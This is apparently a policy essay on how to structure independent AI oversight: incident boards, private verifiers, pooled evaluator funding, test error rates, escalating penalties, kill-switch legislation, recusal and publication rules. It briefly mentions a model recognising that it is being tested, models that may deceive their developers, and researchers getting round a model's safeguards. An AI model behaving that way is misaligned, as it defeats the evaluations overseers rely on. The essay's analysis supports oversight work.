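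The board has already investigated one AI system, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. *FALC* (2026), a paper on AI forensics, reports that the investigators established that both Uber and the safety driver were responsible, and that regulatory changes followed. According to *NTSB Investigation Process*, the board's investigations officially do not determine blame. But a finding of cause can come very close to assigning blame, and the OPCW had the same difficulty before it gained the power to name perpetrators.

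The main weakness of this arrangement is that the regulator must answer the investigators' recommendations within 90 days but doesn't have to accept them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board made 33 recommendations, and in September 2026 it rated the FAA's responses to 11 of them "unacceptable" (Shepardson 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to require a warning system that, according to the board's chair, could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision.

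A bipartisan bill in Congress would create a similar body for AI and cybersecurity (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Such a board would need the power to impound evidence as much as it would need independence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows one incident through three investigations, by the model's developer, the company using the model and an outside regulator. The investigators reach different conclusions because they have different access, and the regulator, who can't see inside the model, has the least.

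### Reasons to keep both jobs in one body

Speed is one reason to let the body that tests models also act on the results. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite. If the testers had to hand their results to a second agency that had to learn the case from the beginning, millions of people might be using the model before that agency reached a decision.

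The testers also know how reliable their results are. An official who has only read the report may trust a weak finding or dismiss a sound one because the company's lawyers objected.

Finally, a body that can punish has leverage. Companies answer questions faster when the person asking can fine them, and the FAA's response to the 2025 collision shows what can happen to recommendations that nobody can enforce. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations similarly argued that voluntary transparency about AI goes only as far as the companies allow, and asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. That is an argument for somebody having enforcement power, though one organisation could do the audits and another could enforce the standards.

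These advantages matter most before a release, when decisions are urgent and depend on technical details. After an incident, investigators need people to admit mistakes, and the regulator may have made some of them, so this is when separation matters most. An AI regulator could therefore test models and decide whether they can be released, while an independent board investigates accidents. Inside the regulator, the officials who set penalties could be different from those who run the tests, so that a company isn't judged by someone who has already made up their mind.

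### Evidence and verdicts

Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work much further. They set out four principles for IVOs, the private verifiers that California will certify:

1. Findings are evidence, not verdicts. The IVO reports what it found, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do about it.
2. The people who set the rules don't apply them. Legislators choose which risks need checking, and standards bodies write the criteria.
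3. The people who apply the rules don't police themselves. A separate body licenses IVOs and reviews their work.
4. The people who pay for evaluations don't control them. Companies pay into a compulsory fund, and its administrator chooses the evaluator.

Under the first principle, evaluators can't delay a launch, so companies have less reason to attack them. The principle also keeps evaluators' claims narrow, since each finding would cover only one version of a system in a stated use.

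However, a finding can have the same effect as a formal verdict. If an official evaluator announced that a model had helped testers plan a biological attack, few regulators could allow it to be sold. Whoever sets the threshold for action can also set it so high that most findings have no effect. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Many serious findings would not meet that threshold.

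The scheme also needs several institutions that don't exist yet, including the fund administrator and the organisations to certify individual evaluators. A government that can't build them all at once could start with the first and fourth principles, since Gujarat's auditors became honest when factories stopped choosing and paying them.

The panel proposed in *Who Can Say No?* would have only the power to publish. Its five to seven members, none from a company under review, would ask developers three questions: who inside the company can stop a dangerous project, who outside checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An acceptable answer would need a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a way to stop the project that someone has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). The panel would publish its judgement next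 to the company's reply.

This would cost little, and the panel could apply its standard consistently because it would judge only whether an answer was complete. But a complete answer can describe a bad arrangement. For example, a company could name someone who has the authority to stop a launch but would never use it.

For this reason, *Who Can Say No?* treats publication as a first step. It also proposes a supervisor inside each frontier developer whom the company can't dismiss and who can stop very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and the use of agents outside a closed test environment. A contract would create this power at first, and a law would follow because a company can withdraw from a contract. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have some stake in the proposal.

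### Which tests a government should run itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems, nearly all American, to see when governments do the checking themselves. The cases included aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. The paper divided each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it.

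Governments did more of the work where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. They also did more where a few firms dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the government only checked the auditors.

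Frontier AI has most of the features that were associated with public auditing. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that government bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could examine companies' management and security and run simpler tests that don't need such access. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this, far more than the EU AI Office's safety unit has.

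The study describes how governments have arranged auditing, but it does not measure whether those arrangements worked or cover enforcement after an audit. The Boeing 737 MAX is a reason for caution. *Who Can Say No?* describes how the FAA let Boeing check much of the plane itself, and two crashes killed 346 people. Making a public body responsible for safety helps only if it has the staff and the will to check.

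### What test errors do to a power to block

A regulator's powers should also fit the accuracy of its tests. Suppose that 5 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average it flags 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones. If the regulator blocks every model that the test flags:

*share of blocks that are mistaken = 9.5 ÷ (4 + 9.5) ≈ 70%*

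This happens even though the test is fairly good, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1.

The regulator could run a second test with the same error rates and block a model only if both tests flag it. If the tests make their errors independently, both will flag 64% of dangerous models (80% × 80%) and 1% of safe ones (10% × 10%). The regulator could instead be stricter and block a model if either test flags it.

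| Rule | Dangerous models blocked | Dangerous models missed | Safe models blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Both of two tests | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Either of two tests | 4.8 | 0.2 | 18.05 | 21% |

Requiring both tests makes most blocks correct. On average, the regulator makes 8.55 fewer mistaken blocks but misses 0.8 more dangerous models (1.8 instead of 1). This is a good trade only if missing a dangerous model does less than about 11 times as much harm as blocking a safe one (8.55 ÷ 0.8). The trade might be worthwhile for a model that could help people commit small frauds, but surely not for one that could help someone start an epidemic.

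A regulator can use different rules for different powers. It could demand more information, or a week's delay, whenever either test flagged a model. Even 18 false alarms would then do limited damage. Keeping a model off the market for months should require both tests to flag it, unless the possible harm is extreme. A short delay after one bad result is easy to justify when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't undo publication.

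Real tests are seldom independent, so a second one usually adds less than the table suggests. If the second test repeated half of the first test's false alarms and confirmed 3.6 of the 4 dangerous models, only 43% of blocks would be correct. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' own staff and contractors, and they cite a warning that shared ideas about risk could produce a "monoculture". Two evaluators may also use the same methods on the same restricted version of a model, and a model that recognises one test may recognise the other. *Who Can Say No?* compares this to the old legal rule that one witness is not enough, and counts one AI model checking another as a single witness.

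Nobody knows these error rates for most real AI tests, or what share of models is dangerous. Regulators could learn something about the error rates by copying forensic laboratories. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them which cases are simulated. If the regulator planted the same flaws for two teams, it would also see how often both teams missed the same flaw.

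### Raising the penalty step by step

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should start with persuasion and move on to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence only if a company keeps refusing to comply. When the company cooperates, the regulator eases off. Most cases should end early because the company knows the penalties will get heavier if it keeps refusing.

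This approach suits AI because the evidence is often weak at first. A mistaken request for information does a developer little harm, and the developer's answer may show whether the test was right. The older cases also show the problem with relying on extreme penalties. Gujarat's pollution board rarely closed plants over small violations, and the indictment of Arthur Andersen helped destroy the firm. For an AI developer, a daily fine or an order to switch off one feature would provide a penalty between a warning and a ban.

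The early steps work only if companies believe the later ones will follow. Before Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023, Switzerland's financial regulator had raised concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but according to *Who Can Say No?* it never used the strongest one.

Evaluators need graduated penalties too. Kalkar and colleagues would give an IVO a deadline to correct a minor problem and make it redo an unsupported analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would get no new work and could lose its licence.

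### Emergency orders with an end date

A warning letter cannot stop an AI agent that is already attacking a network. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The fine for disobeying would be up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before its current term ends.

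*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. That could describe many ordinary software faults, so the definition's scope would depend heavily on the detailed rules, which the federal cybersecurity agency would write. The department's head also answers to the president, who might want to hurt a particular company.

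An urgent order can affect more people than officials expect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way round one model's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, Roll Call reports.

An emergency order should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, unless someone other than the official who issued it agrees to extend it. Officials then have to justify keeping a model off the market, so the company doesn't have to prove that the model should return. *Who Can Say No?* recommends a short stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast appeal. It also points to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall by an amount set in advance, so nobody has to invent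 the rule during a panic.

End dates can become a formality. Congress set end dates for many of the surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, then made most of those powers permanent in 2006. Each extension of an AI order should require new evidence that the danger continues.

### When the evidence is insufficient

Evaluators should also be free to report that they could not reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, because otherwise a company could avoid a bad result by withholding information. They would let an arbitrator make binding decisions on what a company must hand over, and have the evaluator publicly report any gaps that remain.

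The law has to specify what happens when evidence is missing, because a developer that needs no approval could launch its model anyway. The right response depends on why it is missing. If the company refused to provide the evidence, the regulator should treat this like any other refusal and move towards a fine. If the records never existed, the regulator can order the company to start keeping them and repeat the evaluation later.

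Sometimes no reliable test exists, as with many questions about whether a model would deceive its developers. The company can't fix that by cooperating, so fining it would be unfair. Elected politicians then have to decide whether people may use the model while nobody knows how dangerous it is.

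## How to keep an AI oversight body independent and answerable

Officials with strong powers can misuse them or be too afraid to use them. Accountability helps prevent misuse, while officials are less afraid to act when they are insulated from outside pressure, but a single rule can affect both accountability and insulation. For example, the SEC approves the audit regulator's budget, so it can stop waste but can also push inspectors to go easier on auditors.

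In the older cases, accountability harmed independence most when someone could punish an oversight body without giving a reason, as the SEC could with the audit regulator's board. Judges who overturn a decision have to explain what was wrong with it, so it is harder to use a court to help friends.

Insulation harmed accountability most when it was combined with secrecy, as when audit firms challenged inspectors' findings confidentially. But it can also help accountability. The FDA's outside advisers could publicly oppose the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because they did not work for the agency.

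Pressure can come from the firms an oversight body checks, from the government of the day, or from the shared background of its evaluators. A rule that protects against one source of pressure may not protect against the others. The compulsory fee shielded the audit regulator's income against pressure from audit firms, but it did not protect the board from the SEC.

### Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

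Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same will happen in AI, where developers mostly choose and pay their own evaluators. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

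Kalkar and colleagues would replace this arrangement with a pooled fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would stand between developers and auditors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests an AI Assessment Fund that companies could start without a new law. Meta already uses a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts.

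| Arrangement | Who pays | Who assigns the work | Main protection against retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund for IVOs | Companies, by law | A committee at the fund | Companies can't withhold the fee or choose the next evaluator |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | An auditor doesn't need the developer to hire it again |
| AI Assessment Fund | Mainly AI companies, voluntarily | The fund | A protected way to report interference, and penalties for retaliation |
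| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | The board selects its cases | Trustees must agree before a member's contract ends |

The pooled fund would work like this:

1. Companies pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much testing their systems are likely to need.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It belongs to the body that licenses IVOs but has separate governors, and neither companies nor IVOs help govern it. A publicly accountable body approves its budget.
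3. IVOs bid for a job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the access they need.
4. A committee rejects bids that are not good enough technically, then compares the cost of the rest. If several IVOs qualify, it can rotate the work between them.
5. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages. The administrator doesn't see the findings, and an IVO earns no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

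A company can object to an evaluator that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement. The fund also keeps a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the company nor the original evaluator can veto.

The main weakness is that one administrator would control much of the evaluators' income. Evaluators might then worry about displeasing the committee instead of OpenAI. Choosing evaluators at random from the qualified bidders would reduce this risk, and random assignment was part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful.

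The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay the fees. An auditor could then criticise a developer without worrying about losing its next contract. But if a developer could leave the scheme after a bad report, it could threaten the clearinghouse's income instead of the auditor's. Congress could discourage developers from leaving, for example by requiring the government to buy AI only from developers in the scheme.

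Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $60 billion would pay $30 million, about what large American companies pay for financial audits. That is cheap, but companies could decline to join a voluntary fund, just as they could with an opt-in clearinghouse. At least one developer seems open to the idea. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that Anthropic's policy framework supports pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator.

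Even when the company paying for an evaluation doesn't choose the evaluator, it still controls access. An organisation that can work without privileged access has less to lose. In a comment under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the safety group Redwood Research writes that being blackballed by developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Few evaluators of unreleased models could say the same. They would need a legal right of access, as well as the protection from lawsuits that Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, called for at an event described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

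### What Meta's trust protects

Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the Oversight Board for six years, so it could not take the money back after a decision it disliked. Kalkar and colleagues explain that the trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts. These are strong protections for individual members.

They are weaker for the board as a whole, because it needs Meta to keep adding money to its trust. Meta announced another contribution in May 2026. A company that disliked the board's work could let the trust run out of money.

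The trust also can't make Meta take the board's advice. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. An AI developer could likewise fund a very independent panel and ignore any advice that would be expensive to follow. A trust would still be better than a contract that the developer can cancel, and it could start work long before Congress passed a compulsory fee.

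### Insurance and the cost of standards

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favors compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would lose its own money if it judged a reckless developer safe, so it would have reason to check carefully. This could work well for ordinary losses, but an insurer that covered only the first $2 billion of damage would have little financial reason to care whether an accident cost $3 billion or $50 billion. Koivula and Tlaie also note that AI risks are harder to insure than car accidents because they can be global.

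Industry funding can bias the tests themselves as well as the people who run them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that no industry money should pay for deciding what counts as "safe", but that companies could pay for testing tools that every evaluator shares. This division seems sensible, but someone would have to check that the shared tools didn't make some problems easier to miss.

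### Terms of office and the government of the day

Pooled funding does little to stop a government from interfering. The Federation of American Scientists expects Supreme Court rulings, including the one that lets presidents dismiss the leaders of most regulators, to erode neutral oversight by federal agencies. It therefore wants private auditors to do the checking under government supervision. But a president could also pressure the officials who run the federal clearinghouse that would accredit these auditors and assign their audits. Those officials would have less room to do favours if they had to publish their accreditation criteria and assign audits by lot.

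Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body licensing IVOs could itself be private, like ABET, the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. But private status alone did not protect the audit regulator.

Where the law allows it, members of an oversight body should have staggered terms longer than the time between elections, and should serve only once. A member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever decides on it. The six members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single term of eight years. By contrast, members of the EU's scientific panel on AI serve renewable two-year terms, which gives the Commission some leverage over them.

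A single long term may also keep a bad appointee in office for years. The rules should allow removal for serious misconduct or incapacity, after a hearing and with published reasons.

### Shares, jobs and the shortage of experts

An evaluator with shares in a developer loses money if an unfavorable report lowers the company's value. Kalkar and colleagues endorse barring people from evaluating a company if they or their close family directly hold shares in it. This matters in AI because many qualified people used to work for developers, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they often can't sell their shares for some time after leaving. The rule should also cover shares in competitors, because someone who owned part of OpenAI could gain from a damning report on Anthropic.

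Disclosing a conflict of interest is a poor substitute for recusal (staying out of the case). In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

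Future jobs are harder to deal with than shares. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a study of SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that those who left for law firms defending companies against the SEC had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. So the prospect of an industry job doesn't always make people lenient. The effect probably depends on whether the future employer values skill or leniency.

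If evaluators have to wait before joining a company they have examined, the oversight body should pay them during that time, or good candidates may refuse to become evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators after a set period with one company.

These rules leave fewer experts available in a field that has few. *Ecosystem Requirements*, published in 2024 by the US government agency NTIA, described a shortage of people ready to do this work. Many of those who are available have moved between AI companies and oversight work. For example, *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded an institute that develops standards for AI audits.

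Suppose 40 people can lead a certain kind of test, and each has recent ties to two of the five leading developers. Excluding everyone with ties to any developer would leave nobody. A narrower rule, which barred people only from cases involving companies they had ties to, would leave an average of 24 people for each developer. The narrower rule is clearly better while experts are scarce, provided that the oversight body publishes who stepped aside and why.

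### Evaluators who think alike

Recusal doesn't help much when nearly everyone has the same outlook. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a critique by a member of the AI safety community, places METR, Apollo Research and the British institute in one "social cluster" that worries about extinction. A commenter replied that these evaluators had often been instrumental in getting AI regulation passed. Both can be right, because a small community can be good at getting governments to act and still overlook harms that its members don't find interesting.

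The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed assessments could neglect the harms that affect people most. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have opinions. They would have evaluators record the question and methods before testing, document any changes, and report planned tests separately from later exploration. An evaluator who expected a model to be deceptive could still look for deception, but readers would know if the evidence came from the fifth test after four had found nothing. Their proposed fund would also set aside grants for new evaluators, which could bring in people with different training.

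Some forensic laboratories withhold information that might bias an examiner, such as whether the suspect confessed. AI evaluators could do the same by having a second team grade a model's answers without knowing which company made the model or what the first team concluded. Blind grading wouldn't remove the assumptions built into the test, so people from outside the evaluators' community should help choose what to test.

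### Institutionalised distrust

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka described a "paradox of democracy" in which people can trust democratic institutions partly because those institutions are built on distrust. Elections, courts and limited terms guard against the possibility that people in power may be incompetent or dishonest. The legal scholar Johann Laux applies this idea to the people who oversee AI systems, including auditors. He thinks oversight should earn well-placed trust, because trusting an ineffective overseer can leave people worse off.

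Laux proposes six principles. For an AI oversight body, they might mean:

- **Justification:** evaluators and regulators give reasons for their decisions.
- **Periodical mandates:** nobody holds power indefinitely.
- **Collective decisions:** one person can't clear or block a model alone.
- **Limited competence:** each institution has a defined job.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can challenge decisions, and someone answers for mistakes.
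- **Transparency:** outsiders can see how the body works.

Single fixed terms suit this approach because they protect officials from pressure while limiting how long they hold power. Under the same approach, an honest evaluator should accept checks without taking offence, because outsiders can't tell which evaluators are honest.

But too much checking can do harm. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that constant targets and paperwork can distract professionals from their real work and make them defensive. An evaluator who had to justify every query to a model would probably run fewer and more cautious tests. It would be better to concentrate checks on consequential decisions, such as whom to evaluate, what to publish and whether to block a model.

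### Reasons and publication

The US government's voluntary framework for testing models lacks these checks. The Cato Institute (2026) complained in August that the government would not disclose the framework's criteria, the companies it covered or the reasons for its results. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records and sued. The government then released 132 pages, though Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them only "very partly" revealing. A freedom of information law can therefore help, but it is a slow way to learn a regulator's rules.

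The company affected by a decision needs the reasons for it even more than the public does, because it can't correct a factual error in evidence it hasn't seen. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes a dispute over whether one Anthropic product was too dangerous to sell. Anthropic said the government had shown almost none of its evidence. If the evidence is too sensitive to publish, the regulator can show it to company lawyers and engineers with security clearances.

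Kalkar and colleagues propose different levels of disclosure for IVO reports. The company and the licensing body would receive everything, as would a regulator or court when it had to act. A business using the model would see the findings relevant to its own use. The public would get a statement of what the IVO had tested, the overall result and its limitations, and anonymous trends across many evaluations.

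This protects secrets well but gives the public little evidence. Scientists outside the industry could not check a disputed conclusion from a summary, and METR's heavily redacted estimate of Anthropic's progress has the same problem. It would be better to publish the full report by default and make the company justify each cut to an arbitrator. The arbitrator would allow a cut only if publication would help attackers or reveal a real trade secret, and the published report would describe the kind of evidence removed. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably resist this, since they sought a lot of control over publication in their talks with evaluators.

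### Appeals and courts

A company that disputes a finding should be able to get a second technical opinion quickly. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a panel of IVOs that had no part in the original evaluation would review the dispute, and the fund's reserve would pay for it. If the company fixed a problem, the evaluator would retest the model and check that the fix hadn't caused new problems. Unresolved disagreements would stay on the record.

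Appeals can make an oversight body more lenient if only companies can use them. Suppose an evaluator makes ten mistakes that are too harsh and ten that are too lenient. Companies will appeal against only the harsh ones, so even a fair panel will leave the lenient ones uncorrected. The law could also let customers, outside researchers or a public advocate challenge favourable findings. The audit regulator, by contrast, plans to close its investor advocate's office.

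Courts are too slow to be the first to settle technical disputes. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and the EU's courts did not finally reject the fine until 2024. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a case ended. A company facing a ban therefore needs an early hearing on whether to suspend the ban, but an order to preserve logs should usually stay in force during the appeal.

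### Checking the checkers

Kalkar and colleagues want the licensing body to review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, evaluations with serious consequences and evaluations that prompt credible complaints. Random selection matters because companies can fail to notice a careless evaluator, and one that always pleased its clients would attract few complaints. The licensing body would run no evaluations itself, so it would never have to review its own work.

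Someone must also check the licensing body, and there is no final inspector whom everyone can trust. Laux's principle of limited competence offers a partial answer. One institution could license evaluators, another could assign them, and a third could hear appeals, with a legislature able to question all three. This would be expensive, and companies could exploit disputes between the institutions. A small country might reasonably combine some of these jobs, but it should at least keep appeals separate from the original decision.

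### Would people trust such a body?

Polls show strong support for independent oversight in principle. Kalkar and colleagues cite a September 2026 Quinnipiac University survey in which 86% of Americans supported compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if AI development slowed. They also cite a 2025 survey by Fathom, in which 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organizations (IVOs) and 56% would entrust the design of AI guardrails to independent experts. Fathom's results deserve some caution because Fathom promotes IVOs and most respondents probably first heard of them in the survey.

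These polls measure what people say they want, but they don't show whether people would still support an oversight body after it took away a model they used every day. Slower development is an abstract drawback, and a student who loses a free tutor the week before an exam may feel differently about it.

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, 2019) reports many experiments on other institutions. Fair procedures had some effect, but people cared far more about getting the outcome they wanted. This seriously challenges Tyler's more optimistic view. It suggests that appeals and recusal rules won't make a ban popular, though they may still stop bad bans and help good ones survive in court.

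Giving reasons for decisions seems to help. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues described imaginary decisions about schools to people and varied how open the process was. A careful explanation after a closed meeting could make people more willing to accept the procedure. Opening the meeting worked better than explaining afterwards only when the discussion came close to a democratic ideal. An AI regulator might therefore gain more from a clear written explanation than from broadcasting its meetings.

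Studies that compare regulators across countries provide less evidence about which rules produce trust. Martino Maggetti compared 16 Western European regulators in 2007 and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. He later led TiGRE (Trust in Governance and Regulation in Europe), an EU-funded project that surveyed people involved in regulating finance, food safety and data protection in nine countries. Its researchers distinguished good-faith trust from "watchful trust", in which people trust an institution but remain vigilant. Watchful trust is close to what Laux hopes for. But this kind of survey records what people thought at one time, so it can't show that a particular appeal or recusal rule increased trust.

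Researchers could test this more directly by telling people that a regulator had blocked an AI model they used, and randomly varying whether the regulator had published its reasons, allowed an appeal or taken money from the developer's competitors. They could then ask participants whether the regulator should keep the power to block models.
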